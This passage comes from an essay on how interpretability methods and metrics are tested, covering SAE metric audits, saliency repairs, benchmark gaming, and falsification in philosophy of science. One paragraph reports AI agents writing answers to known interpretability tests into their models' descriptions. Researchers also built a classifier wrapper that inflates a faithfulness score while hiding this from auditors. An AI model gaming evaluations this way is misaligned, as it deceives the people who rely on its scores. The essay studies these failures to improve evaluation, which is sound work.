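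The evidence on TPP at N = 500 is mixed. Its score fell during training, which Chanin counts against it, but on the artificial data the score had a correlation of 0.60 with true quality. Chanin distrusts this correlation because it was even higher, at 0.71, for features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. However, a falling score can be correct. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can do that well without learning the true directions. If an SAE's directions got worse while its reconstruction improved, a correct metric of the directions would fall.

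### Where the regress stops

Chanin's audit checks whether metrics meet necessary conditions, so it is itself a set of failure tests, applied to metrics. Chanin accepts that a metric that passes may still be wrong about language models. The conditions can also be mistaken, as with the expectation that scores rise during training. Researchers could test the audit too, but they would need further conditions, which would raise the same doubts.

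Measurement noise is one place where the regress stops in practice. If repeating an evaluation changes the score by more than the gap between two SAEs, one run of each cannot rank them. This argument does not depend on a definition of a correct explanation. However, it can only count against a metric, since an arbitrary number that came out the same every time would pass this test. More runs can also fix the problem. By Chanin's formula, averaging five evaluations of each SAE would lower the threshold for TPP at N = 50 from 0.083 to about 0.03.

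The regress also stops at artificial data, where researchers have a success criterion because they chose the features. They must then show that language models are similar enough to the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often the features were active or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, and nobody knows which version of the data is closest to a language model. Those figures are imprecise because they come from only five trained SAEs per version. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain phenomena they have not thought to include. They describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model.

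Part of their evidence that the artificial data is realistic is that it reproduces patterns from SAEBench. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstruct poorly but do well on both the artificial data and SAEBench. Using the artificial data to judge SAEBench is therefore slightly circular. This would matter more if all the evidence for realism came from metrics that the audit rejects, but some of it comes from probing, which did fairly well.

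Knowing the features does not settle how to score an SAE either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best. Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark but trained SAEs with different settings and matched directions differently. In their comparison, Matryoshka SAEs did worst of four designs, behind BatchTopK, a design that had done worse than Matryoshka in the original comparison.

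### What agreement between metrics shows

Chanin's results suggest that using several metrics does not make up for the unreliability of each one when the SAEs being compared are similar. The metrics' rankings of four very different SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44, but their rankings of four similar ones had an average correlation of only 0.08. Together, the metrics therefore gave little guidance on the small improvements that researchers usually want to measure.

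Metrics can also agree because they all miss the same flaw. Chanin scrambled an SAE's decoder so that each direction belonged to the wrong dictionary entry, then reran all six evaluations.

| Evaluation | Intact SAE | Scrambled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
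| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability showed almost no sign of the damage. All three use only the encoder's record of how active each entry is, so their results are not evidence about the directions. SCR, which Chanin advises researchers to avoid, detected the damage. TPP's score also fell, although the drop is not large compared with its noise. If researchers followed the advice and removed both SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only one of the remaining four evaluations that could detect this fault.

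Disagreement between metrics is also hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they share the same baseline, value function and altered inputs, because otherwise their results may address different questions. Shanklin and colleagues similarly trace disagreements between metrics to three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Replacing the highest-scoring pixels first resembles a test of comprehensiveness, while replacing the lowest-scoring ones first resembles a test of sufficiency, and a reliability check cannot show which of the two a user needs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that metrics for language models' written reasoning measure different notions of faithfulness,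 and recommends clarifying what each one measures over searching for a universal score.

Agreement is more convincing when the tests rely on different assumptions. OpenAI's practice of mixing the texts that most activate a neuron with random ones did badly in two unrelated audits. Oikarinen and colleagues altered the labels and found that such samples favour descriptions that are too broad. Chen instead exploited the order of the texts, since OpenAI's files listed the most activating ones first. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five texts had a correlation of 0.227 with the neurons' real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions.

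## How methods overfit to known tests

Researchers building an explanation method usually know which tests people will apply to it. They can therefore overfit to a test, raising the method's score without making its explanations more correct. A test that separates good existing methods from bad ones may stop doing so once people design methods to pass it.

### Repairing a method to pass

Gradient times input had mixed results on the randomization tests, partly because its maps kept the outline of the image. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a fix in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They noticed that when a network classified a handwritten 3, the maps for other labels, such as 5 and 7, also showed the 3. Their method therefore compares each pixel's scores across all the labels. It keeps a positive score for the chosen label only if the pixel has no higher score for any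 other label, and a negative score only if the pixel has no lower one. It sets every other pixel to zero.

No label has an advantage on a random network, so Gupta and Arora reason that with k labels, a pixel becomes blank with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The probability is closer to 1 − 2/k, or 99.8%, because a pixel can survive with either the highest positive or the lowest negative score. Randomizing the network's weights therefore changes the map drastically. When Gupta and Arora randomized any single layer of the classifier VGG-19, the repaired map went almost blank, while the original method's map still showed the outline of a bird.

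The rule also has a justification that doesn't involve random networks. Under gradient times input, a label's pixel scores add up at least roughly to the network's output for that label, so each score can be read as that pixel's contribution to the output. Suppose a network gives "husky" a higher output than "wolf" because of two pixels.

| | Score for husky | Score for wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 6 | 7 |
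| Pixel B | 4 | 1 |
| Output | 10 | 8 |

The competition removes pixel A, which favours "wolf", and keeps pixel B. The resulting map is a sensible explanation of why the network chose "husky" over "wolf", but a poor one of what produced the husky score, since pixel A supplied 6 of the 10 units. The repair has changed what the map explains, so although the map passes more tests, it is worse for a user who wanted to know where the husky score came from.

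Passing is also weak evidence that the repaired maps are accurate for trained networks. The same arithmetic would let maps pass with any scores that are random across labels on a random network, whatever those scores mean on a trained one. Gupta and Arora explain that the map should survive on a trained network because the output for the predicted label is often two to four times the others, so that label wins more pixels. Their explanation doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the important ones.

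The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged repaired theories by whether they also succeeded at something new. Gupta and Arora report only randomization tests, which they judged by eye, and some example maps that they found comparable in quality to the originals. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022), a later paper they both worked on, compares saliency methods on five measures but includes only the unrepaired gradient times input. The repaired method would probably do badly on Hedström and colleagues' newer randomization test, which methods pass when their maps become more complex on a random network, because a nearly blank map is less complex.

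### Searching for the best score

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) took a more direct approach. They reasoned that if a metric measures the quality of an explanation, one can search for the explanation with the highest score. Their target combined comprehensiveness, the drop in the network's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, with sufficiency, the drop when only those words are kept. It subtracts the second from the first and averages the difference over every number of top-ranked words.

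They explained a sentiment classifier's predictions for sentences from film reviews. The average sentence had 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, so they could not try every ranking. Their search starts by trying each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats. Even a search that kept only one partial ranking beat LIME, the best existing method, by 0.697 to 0.649 in less than a tenth of the time.

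The search could be exploiting the metric, so Zhou and Shah also tried the explanations on other tests, including sentences with planted words or phrases that determined the label. For a sentence with k planted words, they measured the share of the k top-ranked words that were planted. The last column below averages this share over six kinds of planted text.

| Method | Target score | Share of words deleted before the label changes (lower is better) | Precision on planted answers |
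|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.20 |

Bad overfitting should have made the search do much worse on other tests, but it needed the fewest deletions to change the label and found planted words as well as LIME did. On three further metrics, it came third on two and fifth on one that Zhou and Shah consider flawed because random explanations did best on it. They also added noise to the rankings, expecting the scores of explanations that exploited the network's quirks to fall quickly. The search's scores fell only slightly faster than those of the other methods.

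These results count against the idea that optimizing a metric always ruins it. However, the other metrics mostly delete words from the same sentences and measure the effect on the same network, so a method that does well on one is likely to do well on another. The planted answers are a more independent test, and on them the search had no higher average precision than LIME, despite its higher target score. The search did best when only one label's sentences contained a planted phrase, a case that closely matches what the metric measures. When both labels had planted phrases, its precision was 0.67, lower than the plain gradient's 0.70. The target score separates good methods from random rankings, but small differences among the top-scoring methods do not seem to track correctness.

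### Every metric defines a method

Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, which they call the duality of definition and evaluation. Any metric defines a method, the one that returns the explanation with the highest score. Any method also defines a metric, which scores an explanation by how close it is to that method's output.

Occlusion for text deletes one word at a time and uses the change in the network's output as that word's importance. One published metric computes the rank correlation between an explanation's scores and the changes in output when single words are deleted. Occlusion gets a perfect 1.000 because those changes are its scores. LIME's 0.527 therefore shows how far LIME differs from occlusion, and counts against LIME only if occlusion is the right definition of importance. It may not be, since occlusion can give low scores to both "superb" and "wonderful" when either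 word alone would be enough for a positive label.

Researchers who adopt a graded metric are therefore adopting a candidate definition, even if they think of it as a neutral check. This is still true if they add more metrics. Zhou and Shah point out that a search could include the added metrics in its target, so a weighted average of ten metrics also defines a method, and somebody has to choose the weights. A yes-or-no failure test commits researchers to less, because it defines a class of acceptable methods rather than a single one.

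Tests with planted answers are hard to optimize for directly because they use information that the method does not have. A search can compute comprehensiveness from the network and the text alone, but it cannot compute the precision of its own results without knowing which words the experimenters planted. Hidden labels protect tests of a classifier's accuracy in the same way, but planted answers offer this protection only for the kinds of mechanism that people know how to plant.

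### Raising the score without learning more about the network

Researchers can also improve a score by processing the explanation in a way that doesn't depend on the network. Song, Cha and Seo demonstrated this with ROAR, a widely used test of saliency maps, in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). ROAR deletes the pixels that a map scores highest from all the images, trains a new network on what remains, and rates the map higher the more accuracy falls. Retraining is meant to ensure that accuracy falls because the deleted pixels were informative, not because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on.

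Song and colleagues blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of deletion. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases.

Blurring could improve a map by removing noise. Averaging neighbouring scores can bring each one closer to its true value, even though the blurred map contains no more information. But noise removal cannot explain the result of another of their experiments, which used no information about the network. On a dataset of bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. A rectangle can remove the whole bird, whereas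 scattered deletions leave it recognizable. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps with large connected regions, whether or not those regions mattered to the original network.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised scores without changing the predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A review doesn't look normal once the words its explanation marks as important are deleted, so they trained a detector to recognize such fragments and wrapped it around the original classifier. The wrapped classifier treats whole reviews as before, but when the detector recognizes a review with its explanation removed, the classifier sets its confidence in the original label to zero.

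Suppose the classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper reduces the second figure to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum possible for this review. In the experiment on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights. Sufficiency barely changed, because the classifier was already confident when it saw only the highlighted words.

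The wrapper also raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without it. The paper reports the same figures for random explanations on a second dataset, which may be a copying error, but on a third dataset their score also rose, from 0.10 to 0.75.

The trick requires control over the classifier, which a researcher comparing methods on somebody else's network doesn't have, so it doesn't show that published comprehensiveness scores are generally inflated. It matters most when a company supplies both a model and the evidence that its explanations are faithful. An auditor who checked the predictions and explanations on ordinary texts would find no difference, even though the score had changed almost fivefold.

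Repairing the metric did not solve the problem either. EVAL-X was designed to catch explanations that merely signal the predicted label, such as highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". It trains a separate classifier on randomly masked texts and checks whether that classifier can recover the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues took only the predicted label from the original classifier, then highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. This method does not test whether those words influenced the original classifier, though some may have. The separate classifier still reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the original's 92.5% that the threshold they used did not flag the method.

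Hsia and colleagues accept that people will optimize a benchmark, since that is what benchmarks are for, but they think raising the score should require real progress. Lowering the error on ImageNet, for example, required better computer vision. They compare the present metrics to early attempts to define privacy mathematically, which critics rejected one after another before the field settled on differential privacy. On this view, a failed metric can still help researchers find a better definition.

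### Trying many variants

Nobody has to aim at a flaw for a bad method to pass. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An attempt could be a different setting, dataset, similarity measure or random seed. Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose twenty SAEs are equally good, and each one's scores vary across repeated evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.03. If researchers evaluate each SAE once, the highest score will be, on average, about 0.056 above their shared true score. If they report only that score, the SAE that got it will look like an improvement.

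Selection can also favour settings that exploit a flaw in the metric. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues studied methods that look for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's prediction. The usual measure, insertion, keeps the highest-scoring pixels, turns the rest grey, and averages the network's confidence over different numbers of pixels kept. But the shape of the grey area can also influence the network. One network gave "frog" almost no probability for a picture of a bird, yet the researchers found a map of pixel scores that raised its average confidence in "frog" to 0.71.

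They therefore introduced soundness, which penalizes a method if its maps lead the network to assign a high probability to a label it had originally given a low one. The table compares three settings of their method with two maps made without using the network, on 1,000 photographs.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Soundness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothing, coarse map | 0.80 | 0.65 |
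| Strong smoothing, full resolution | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Strong smoothing, coarse map | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Bright spot in the centre | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.69 |

A researcher who chose the setting by insertion score alone would pick the first, which has lower soundness than a random map. The highest insertion scores are also not very informative, because a bright spot in the centre, where the object usually is, scores the same as the recommended setting.

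### Reusing a test set

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which people repeatedly use the results of one test to choose what to try next. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 how this can make a public leaderboard misleading. Suppose someone enters a competition with 10,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting 1,000 sets of random guesses. They keep the 500 or so sets that score above 50% and answer each question with the majority guess among them. The combined answers will score about 57% on the competition's questions, but still 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt proposed updating a leaderboard only when a submission beats the previous best score by a clear margin.

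Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related safeguard in the same year. Their procedure compares a result on the training data with the result on withheld data. If the two are close, researchers see only the training result. If not, they see the withheld result with random noise added. Each answer then reveals little about the withheld data, so researchers can reuse that data many more times.

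Reusing test sets seems to have caused less overfitting in image classification than the theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. But the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If later classifiers had owed their success to overfitting, their advantage should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

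This is reassuring about reusing the same images, but only partly so about explanation metrics, because a method can also overfit to a test's scoring rule, and fresh data will not reveal that. ImageNet's labels provide a success criterion for each image, so the main risk was that a classifier would fit those particular images. ROAR has no such criterion, and its bias toward connected regions would persist on any new set of similar photographs. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper likewise worked on reviews outside its training data.

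### AI agents as developers of methods

AI agents can try far more variants than people can. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), agents repeatedly modified predictive models to make them accurate and easy for other AI agents to interpret. These models are meant to be readable in themselves, so the task differs somewhat from explaining an existing neural network. The agents used one set of interpretability tests while modifying the models, and the researchers withheld another set.

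Some models scored much lower on the withheld tests. When the researchers read those models' text descriptions, they often found answers to the known tests written into them, a literal form of overfitting. But some of the progress was real, since giving the evolved models to four data-science agents improved the agents' results on a separate benchmark.

Other recent work tests agents that use explanation methods. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) scores ten agents on discovering features with existing SAE tools and reports real ability, with Kimi K3 in first place. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent that designs its own experiments to explain parts of a network. The agent's explanations appeared to agree with those of human experts, but this agreement concealed problems with the evaluation. The paper also warns that such systems can give substantially different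 answers between runs, so anyone who reports only the best run gets extra attempts at passing.

### Withheld tests, later tests and complete records

A withheld test works best when it differs in kind from the known ones. New questions of the same type were enough to catch the agents that had memorized answers, but catching a blurred map or a wrapped classifier requires a test with a different rule, such as one with a planted answer. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using such engineered tasks to compare methods for a particular purpose, rather than to rule a method out altogether. Withheld tests also become less effective with use, because researchers learn something about the test from every score they see. An organization that runs them would have to limit how often it reports results, or replace the tests.

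A test invented after a method is finished gives similar protection, since the method's designers could not have tuned the method to pass it. But a method can still pass by accident. Jason Phang and colleagues reported in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that their maps passed both ROAR and the weight randomization test. Two years later, their method also scored 0.84 on soundness, equal to the best setting in the table above. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues found that it did so by returning the same map for every label. It made no separate maps to support the labels that the network had rejected, so it could hardly make the network confident in them.

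When they gave their own method the same shortcut, its soundness rose sharply without making its maps any worse at preserving the network's predictions. They then added a measure of how hard a method tries to justify less likely labels, and the methods that use a single map for all labels did badly on it. The new measure may have loopholes too. Also, only the older methods were designed before the soundness test, because its inventors designed their own method with soundness in mind. A fair comparison would need another test that neither group of designers had known about.

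Preregistration addresses luck and selective reporting. Researchers publish their method's settings, the tests and the pass marks before they run anything, so they can't pick the best of twenty attempts afterwards. They can still explore beforehand, as long as they then freeze the method and test it on something new. But preregistration wouldn't fix a flawed metric. A team could announce in advance that it would blur its maps and run ROAR, follow the plan exactly, and still get a better score without producing better explanations.

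Reporting every test run is less demanding and would help even when researchers did not plan ahead. Readers can correct for twenty attempts as they would for voxels in a brain scan, by lowering the threshold for each attempt from 5% to 0.25%, but only if they know about all twenty. The record should include abandoned settings and datasets as well as the final tests, along with any known source of bias in a score. Song and colleagues, for instance, recommend reporting a map's smoothness alongside its ROAR score. Complete records are tedious for people to keep, but the software that runs an AI agent can log every attempt automatically.

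## What falsification requires of a test

Researchers who rely on failure tests can appeal to the well-known view that experiments can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. If physicists can work without proof, researchers who study explanations might be able to work without a success criterion. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the philosophers who developed this view, and their critics, required of a test.

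### Corroboration without proof

In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two theories he had met in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that the sun would bend starlight, so stars seen near it during an eclipse would appear slightly displaced. Photographs without the displacement would have refuted the theory. Alfred Adler's psychology traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. On Adler's theory, a man who drowns a child may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save one may need to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that the theory would not fit, and came to see this as its weakness.

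For Popper, a good theory rules things out, and a bolder theory rules out more. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" is bolder than "all planets move in ellipses" because it covers more bodies and allows fewer orbits. Popper called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it, but he denied that survival made it true or even probable. He wanted scientists to assess which tests a hypothesis had withstood rather than how likely it was. He would presumably have objected to the earlier calculation in which ten passes raised a method's probability of being correct from 10% to 51%.

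Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a claim about neural networks bolder. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature such as curves, are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what being the foundation involves. An improved version predicts that switching off such neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that the drop in accuracy on images containing a neuron's feature will be proportional to that neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case switching off such a direction will lower accuracy more.

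Experiments have refuted some claims of this kind. Alec Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a language model that seemed to track sentiment, but when other researchers switched it off, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. That experiment could not show whether the network had needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. In a separate study, Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty for neurons that responded selectively to particular classes. The networks largely did not need this selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance.

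### Stating a claim before testing it

Popper's argument removes the need to prove a theory, but it still requires a theory to test. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) states that someone must formulate a statement before anyone can examine it. A theory is falsifiable only if it is inconsistent with some possible observation. Physicists could not prove Einstein's theory, but they knew what it predicted about starlight.

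The output of an explanation method often becomes a claim only when someone interprets it. For the small model f(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ and the input (2, 5), the gradient is (3, 0) and gradient times input is (6, 0). Without an interpretation, neither pair rules out anything the model might do. The table interprets a score in two possible ways and compares the resulting predictions with the model's output.

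| Scores | Meaning given to the score for x₁ | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Rise in output if x₁ goes from 2 to 3 | 9 | 9 |
| (6, 0) | Rise in output if x₁ goes from 2 to 3 | 12 | 9 |
| (3, 0) | Fall in output if x₁ goes from 2 to 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | Fall in output if x₁ goes from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of scores is right on one interpretation and wrong on the other. Falsification can therefore replace a way to prove that an explanation is correct, but it can't replace a statement of what the explanation means.

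That statement can be much narrower than a general definition of a correct explanation, as long as it is precise enough for researchers to recognize a contrary result. The randomization test assumes only that a map is supposed to be about the trained network, but a map can easily satisfy a claim that weak.

A precise claim may still not be worth making. For example, no test would refute the claim that (27, 0) gives the cubes of the model's weights.

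The claim also determines which tests are fair. One version of Leavitt and Morcos's paper requires every saliency method to be implementation invariant, but the workshop version makes this requirement depend on what the researcher wants to know.

Popper allowed people to change a claim after it failed if they treated the result as a new theory and tested it afresh. Someone whose gradient map fails as an account of contributions may reply that it only described small changes. That reply is legitimate, but tests of the old claim do not count as support for the new one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, set numerical pass marks before the analysis so that nobody could quietly weaken a claim that missed them. It credits this rule with three of its most useful results, including the finding that, near the end of training, attribution patching's estimates tended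 to run opposite to the effects they were supposed to approximate.

### Which assumption failed

Even a precise claim rarely predicts anything by itself. Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrated this with the speed of light. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many people concluded that light must be a wave. Duhem objected that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles. The experiment showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but it didn't show which part.

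The failure of the particle theory of light also did not prove the wave theory, because physicists can never be sure they have thought of every alternative. Duhem pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had since explained light as an electrical disturbance. For the same reason, researchers cannot certify an explanation as correct because it is the only one left after testing.

W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can keep believing any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, which can include the laws of logic. The philosopher Donald Gillies distinguishes this claim from Duhem's narrower thesis about physics, which is enough to raise a difficulty for failure tests.

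Guided Backpropagation's failure on the weight randomization test counts against the claim that its maps show what a network has learned only if several other assumptions hold. Two of these are that the trained and random networks relied on different parts of the image, and that the similarity measure would detect the difference. Yona and Greenfeld questioned the first assumption, and Binder and colleagues questioned the second.

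People can often test an assumption separately, which limits what they can blame for a failed test. For example, pure noise gets an almost perfect score on the similarity measure, which is evidence against the measure whether or not Guided Backpropagation is sound. Duhem thought logic could not determine when to give up a theory. He left the decision to scientists' "good sense", but admitted that they might quarrel over it for a long time.

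Popper instead accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. His example of an unacceptable one was the hypothesis that objects contract as they move, which he thought only reconciled an existing theory with an experiment. Yona and Greenfeld's defence was acceptable by this rule because it correctly predicted that the maps would differ on tasks where trained and random networks rely on different parts of the input.

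### Repairs that predict something new

Historians object that scientists rarely drop a theory when it first fails. Lakatos (1973) pointed out in *Science and Pseudoscience* that when Newton published his theory, everyone knew it could not properly explain the moon's motion. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagines an astronomer who sees a planet stray from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer blames an unseen planet. When a new telescope fails to find it, the astronomer blames a dust cloud, and when a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer blames a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite's instruments.

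Astronomers discovered Neptune by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. If they had followed a strict rule of rejecting any theory whose prediction fails, they would have given up Newton's very successful theory of gravity too early.

Lakatos therefore judged a whole research programme by its record over time. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to successful predictions of new facts, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if its changes only accommodate known facts. Gupta and Arora's repair of gradient times input would have been progressive if it had led to a successful new prediction, for instance that deleting the surviving pixels from a picture of a husky would make the network favour "wolf".

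Leavitt and Morcos observe that some researchers who exposed faults in saliency methods designed more robust replacements, and others then found serious faults in those. They take this to show that iteration and replication are important. Lakatos would also have asked whether each replacement predicted anything new.

The history is a good reason not to abandon a line of research after one failed test. Lakatos thought that a young programme might need decades, and that only a better theory can refute an existing one. But he was discussing what scientists should work on. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a saliency map can reject a bad one before a better one exists. Researchers can keep working on a method while warning others not to rely on it, provided they publish its failures, as Lakatos also required.

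### Lenient and severe tests

Popper counted a successful prediction as support for a theory only if it came from a genuine attempt to refute the theory. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, put this in terms of probability, arguing that passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. She calls this probability of failure the test's severity.

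Suppose an explanation predicts how a network will respond to ten independent interventions, and passes if at least nine predictions are right. Because of measurement noise, a correct explanation gets each prediction right 98% of the time. The researcher can choose interventions whose results an incorrect explanation would also usually predict correctly, or ones whose results it would predict correctly at most half the time.

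| Test | Incorrect explanation's success rate per intervention | Correct explanation passes | Incorrect explanation passes | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 98% | 74% | 26% |
| Severe | 50% | 98% | 1% | 99% |

An explanation could get nine out of ten predictions right on either a lenient test or a demanding one. Interventions that barely affect the network tend to make a test lenient, since almost any explanation will correctly predict that not much happens.

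A test can be severe for one error and useless for another. In the two-pathway network, testing the output is certain to expose the empty circuit but has no chance of exposing {A}, however many times researchers repeat it. The problem is more serious for Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps, which also fitted untrained models. A perfect fit to a trained model was therefore not a severe test of whether that model ran the algorithm.

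Judging a test's severity requires an estimate of how often incorrect explanations pass it, but not of how many candidate explanations are correct, which the earlier probability calculation needed. Nobody can estimate that pass rate for a map with no stated claim, because nobody has said what it would mean for the map to be wrong.

### Explanations that can fit anything

A test becomes lenient when the class of possible explanations is so flexible that one of them will fit almost any result. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares Popper's ideas with a standard measure of this flexibility, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a class of hypotheses is the size of the largest set of points that the class can fit under every possible labeling.

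If three points on a sheet of paper form a triangle and each is marked with a plus or minus sign, some straight line will separate the pluses from the minuses, whatever the signs. This isn't true of any set of four points. For example, if the points form a square, with pluses at two opposite corners and minuses at the other two, no line separates them. The VC dimension of straight lines, which is the size of the largest set of points they can separate whatever the signs, is therefore three. A line that fits the triangle is no evidence of a real pattern, because some line would have fitted any choice of signs.

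A good fit to enough examples supports a probabilistic guarantee about new examples from the same source only if the VC dimension is finite. This helps explain why Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could fit one set of names perfectly and then do badly on another.

An explanation can look simple and still be too flexible to test. A sine wave with one adjustable parameter, its frequency, can separate arbitrarily many points on a line into any two groups if it oscillates fast enough, so its VC dimension is infinite. Popper, however, had considered sine waves simple and therefore easy to refute.

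Popper's measure was the largest number of observations that cannot refute a theory, however unfavourable they are. For straight lines, this number is two, because three points in a row with the signs plus, minus, plus would refute the claim that a line separates them. Corfield and colleagues suggest that the two measures may suit different activities, since VC theory concerns data as they arrive, whereas Popper's scientist looks for the most damaging case. Seldin and Schölkopf propose a similar explanation in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*.

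People who study neural networks can usually choose their interventions, so they can test explanations as Popper's scientist does. They have reason to do so, because a guarantee of accuracy on new examples does not show that an explanation describes the network's mechanism. For example, a probe with a low VC dimension could accurately read information that the network never uses.

### Recent calls for falsifiable claims

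In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations could help evaluate models alongside benchmark scores if they make falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. They consider a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine words in Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both claims are falsifiable, and both hold for every sentence like those in the training data. A sentence about a male nurse could distinguish between them. Lee and colleagues therefore call falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and want explanations to predict what happens in unfamiliar cases.

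They also rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. SAEs, for example, get "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility. These ratings are broad judgements, and falsifiability is a property of claims more than of methods. The same SAE could yield both the vague claim "this direction represents refusal" and the claim "strengthening this direction will make the model refuse at least 80% of these requests", which is easy to refute.

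Researchers also often claim more than their method can support, such as when they infer from a probe alone that some information causes a network's behaviour, according to ratings in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Four language models each rated at least 166 claims and judged that between 34% and 51% went too far. The raters agreed only moderately, so the exact rate is uncertain. The paper recommends that researchers state what kind of claim they are making and how far it extends.

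Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for explainability papers has separate items for whether a paper defines its goal precisely and whether its claims are falsifiable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes stating properties of interpretable models mathematically. A researcher could then disprove the claim that a model has a certain symmetry by analysing the model, and would need user studies only for claims about what people can predict or do with it. The analysis can settle whether a model has the property, but people still have to agree on the premises for treating that property as a sign of interpretability.

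## Temperature, randomness and software: testing without a settled definition

Interpretability researchers are testing for something they cannot define, as people in other fields have done before them. Physicists relied on thermometers before they had a satisfactory definition of temperature. Mathematicians argued for decades about what makes a sequence random, and programmers often test software without knowing what its output should be. Failure tests were useful in all three fields, but for different reasons.

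### Thermometers with no true temperature to check

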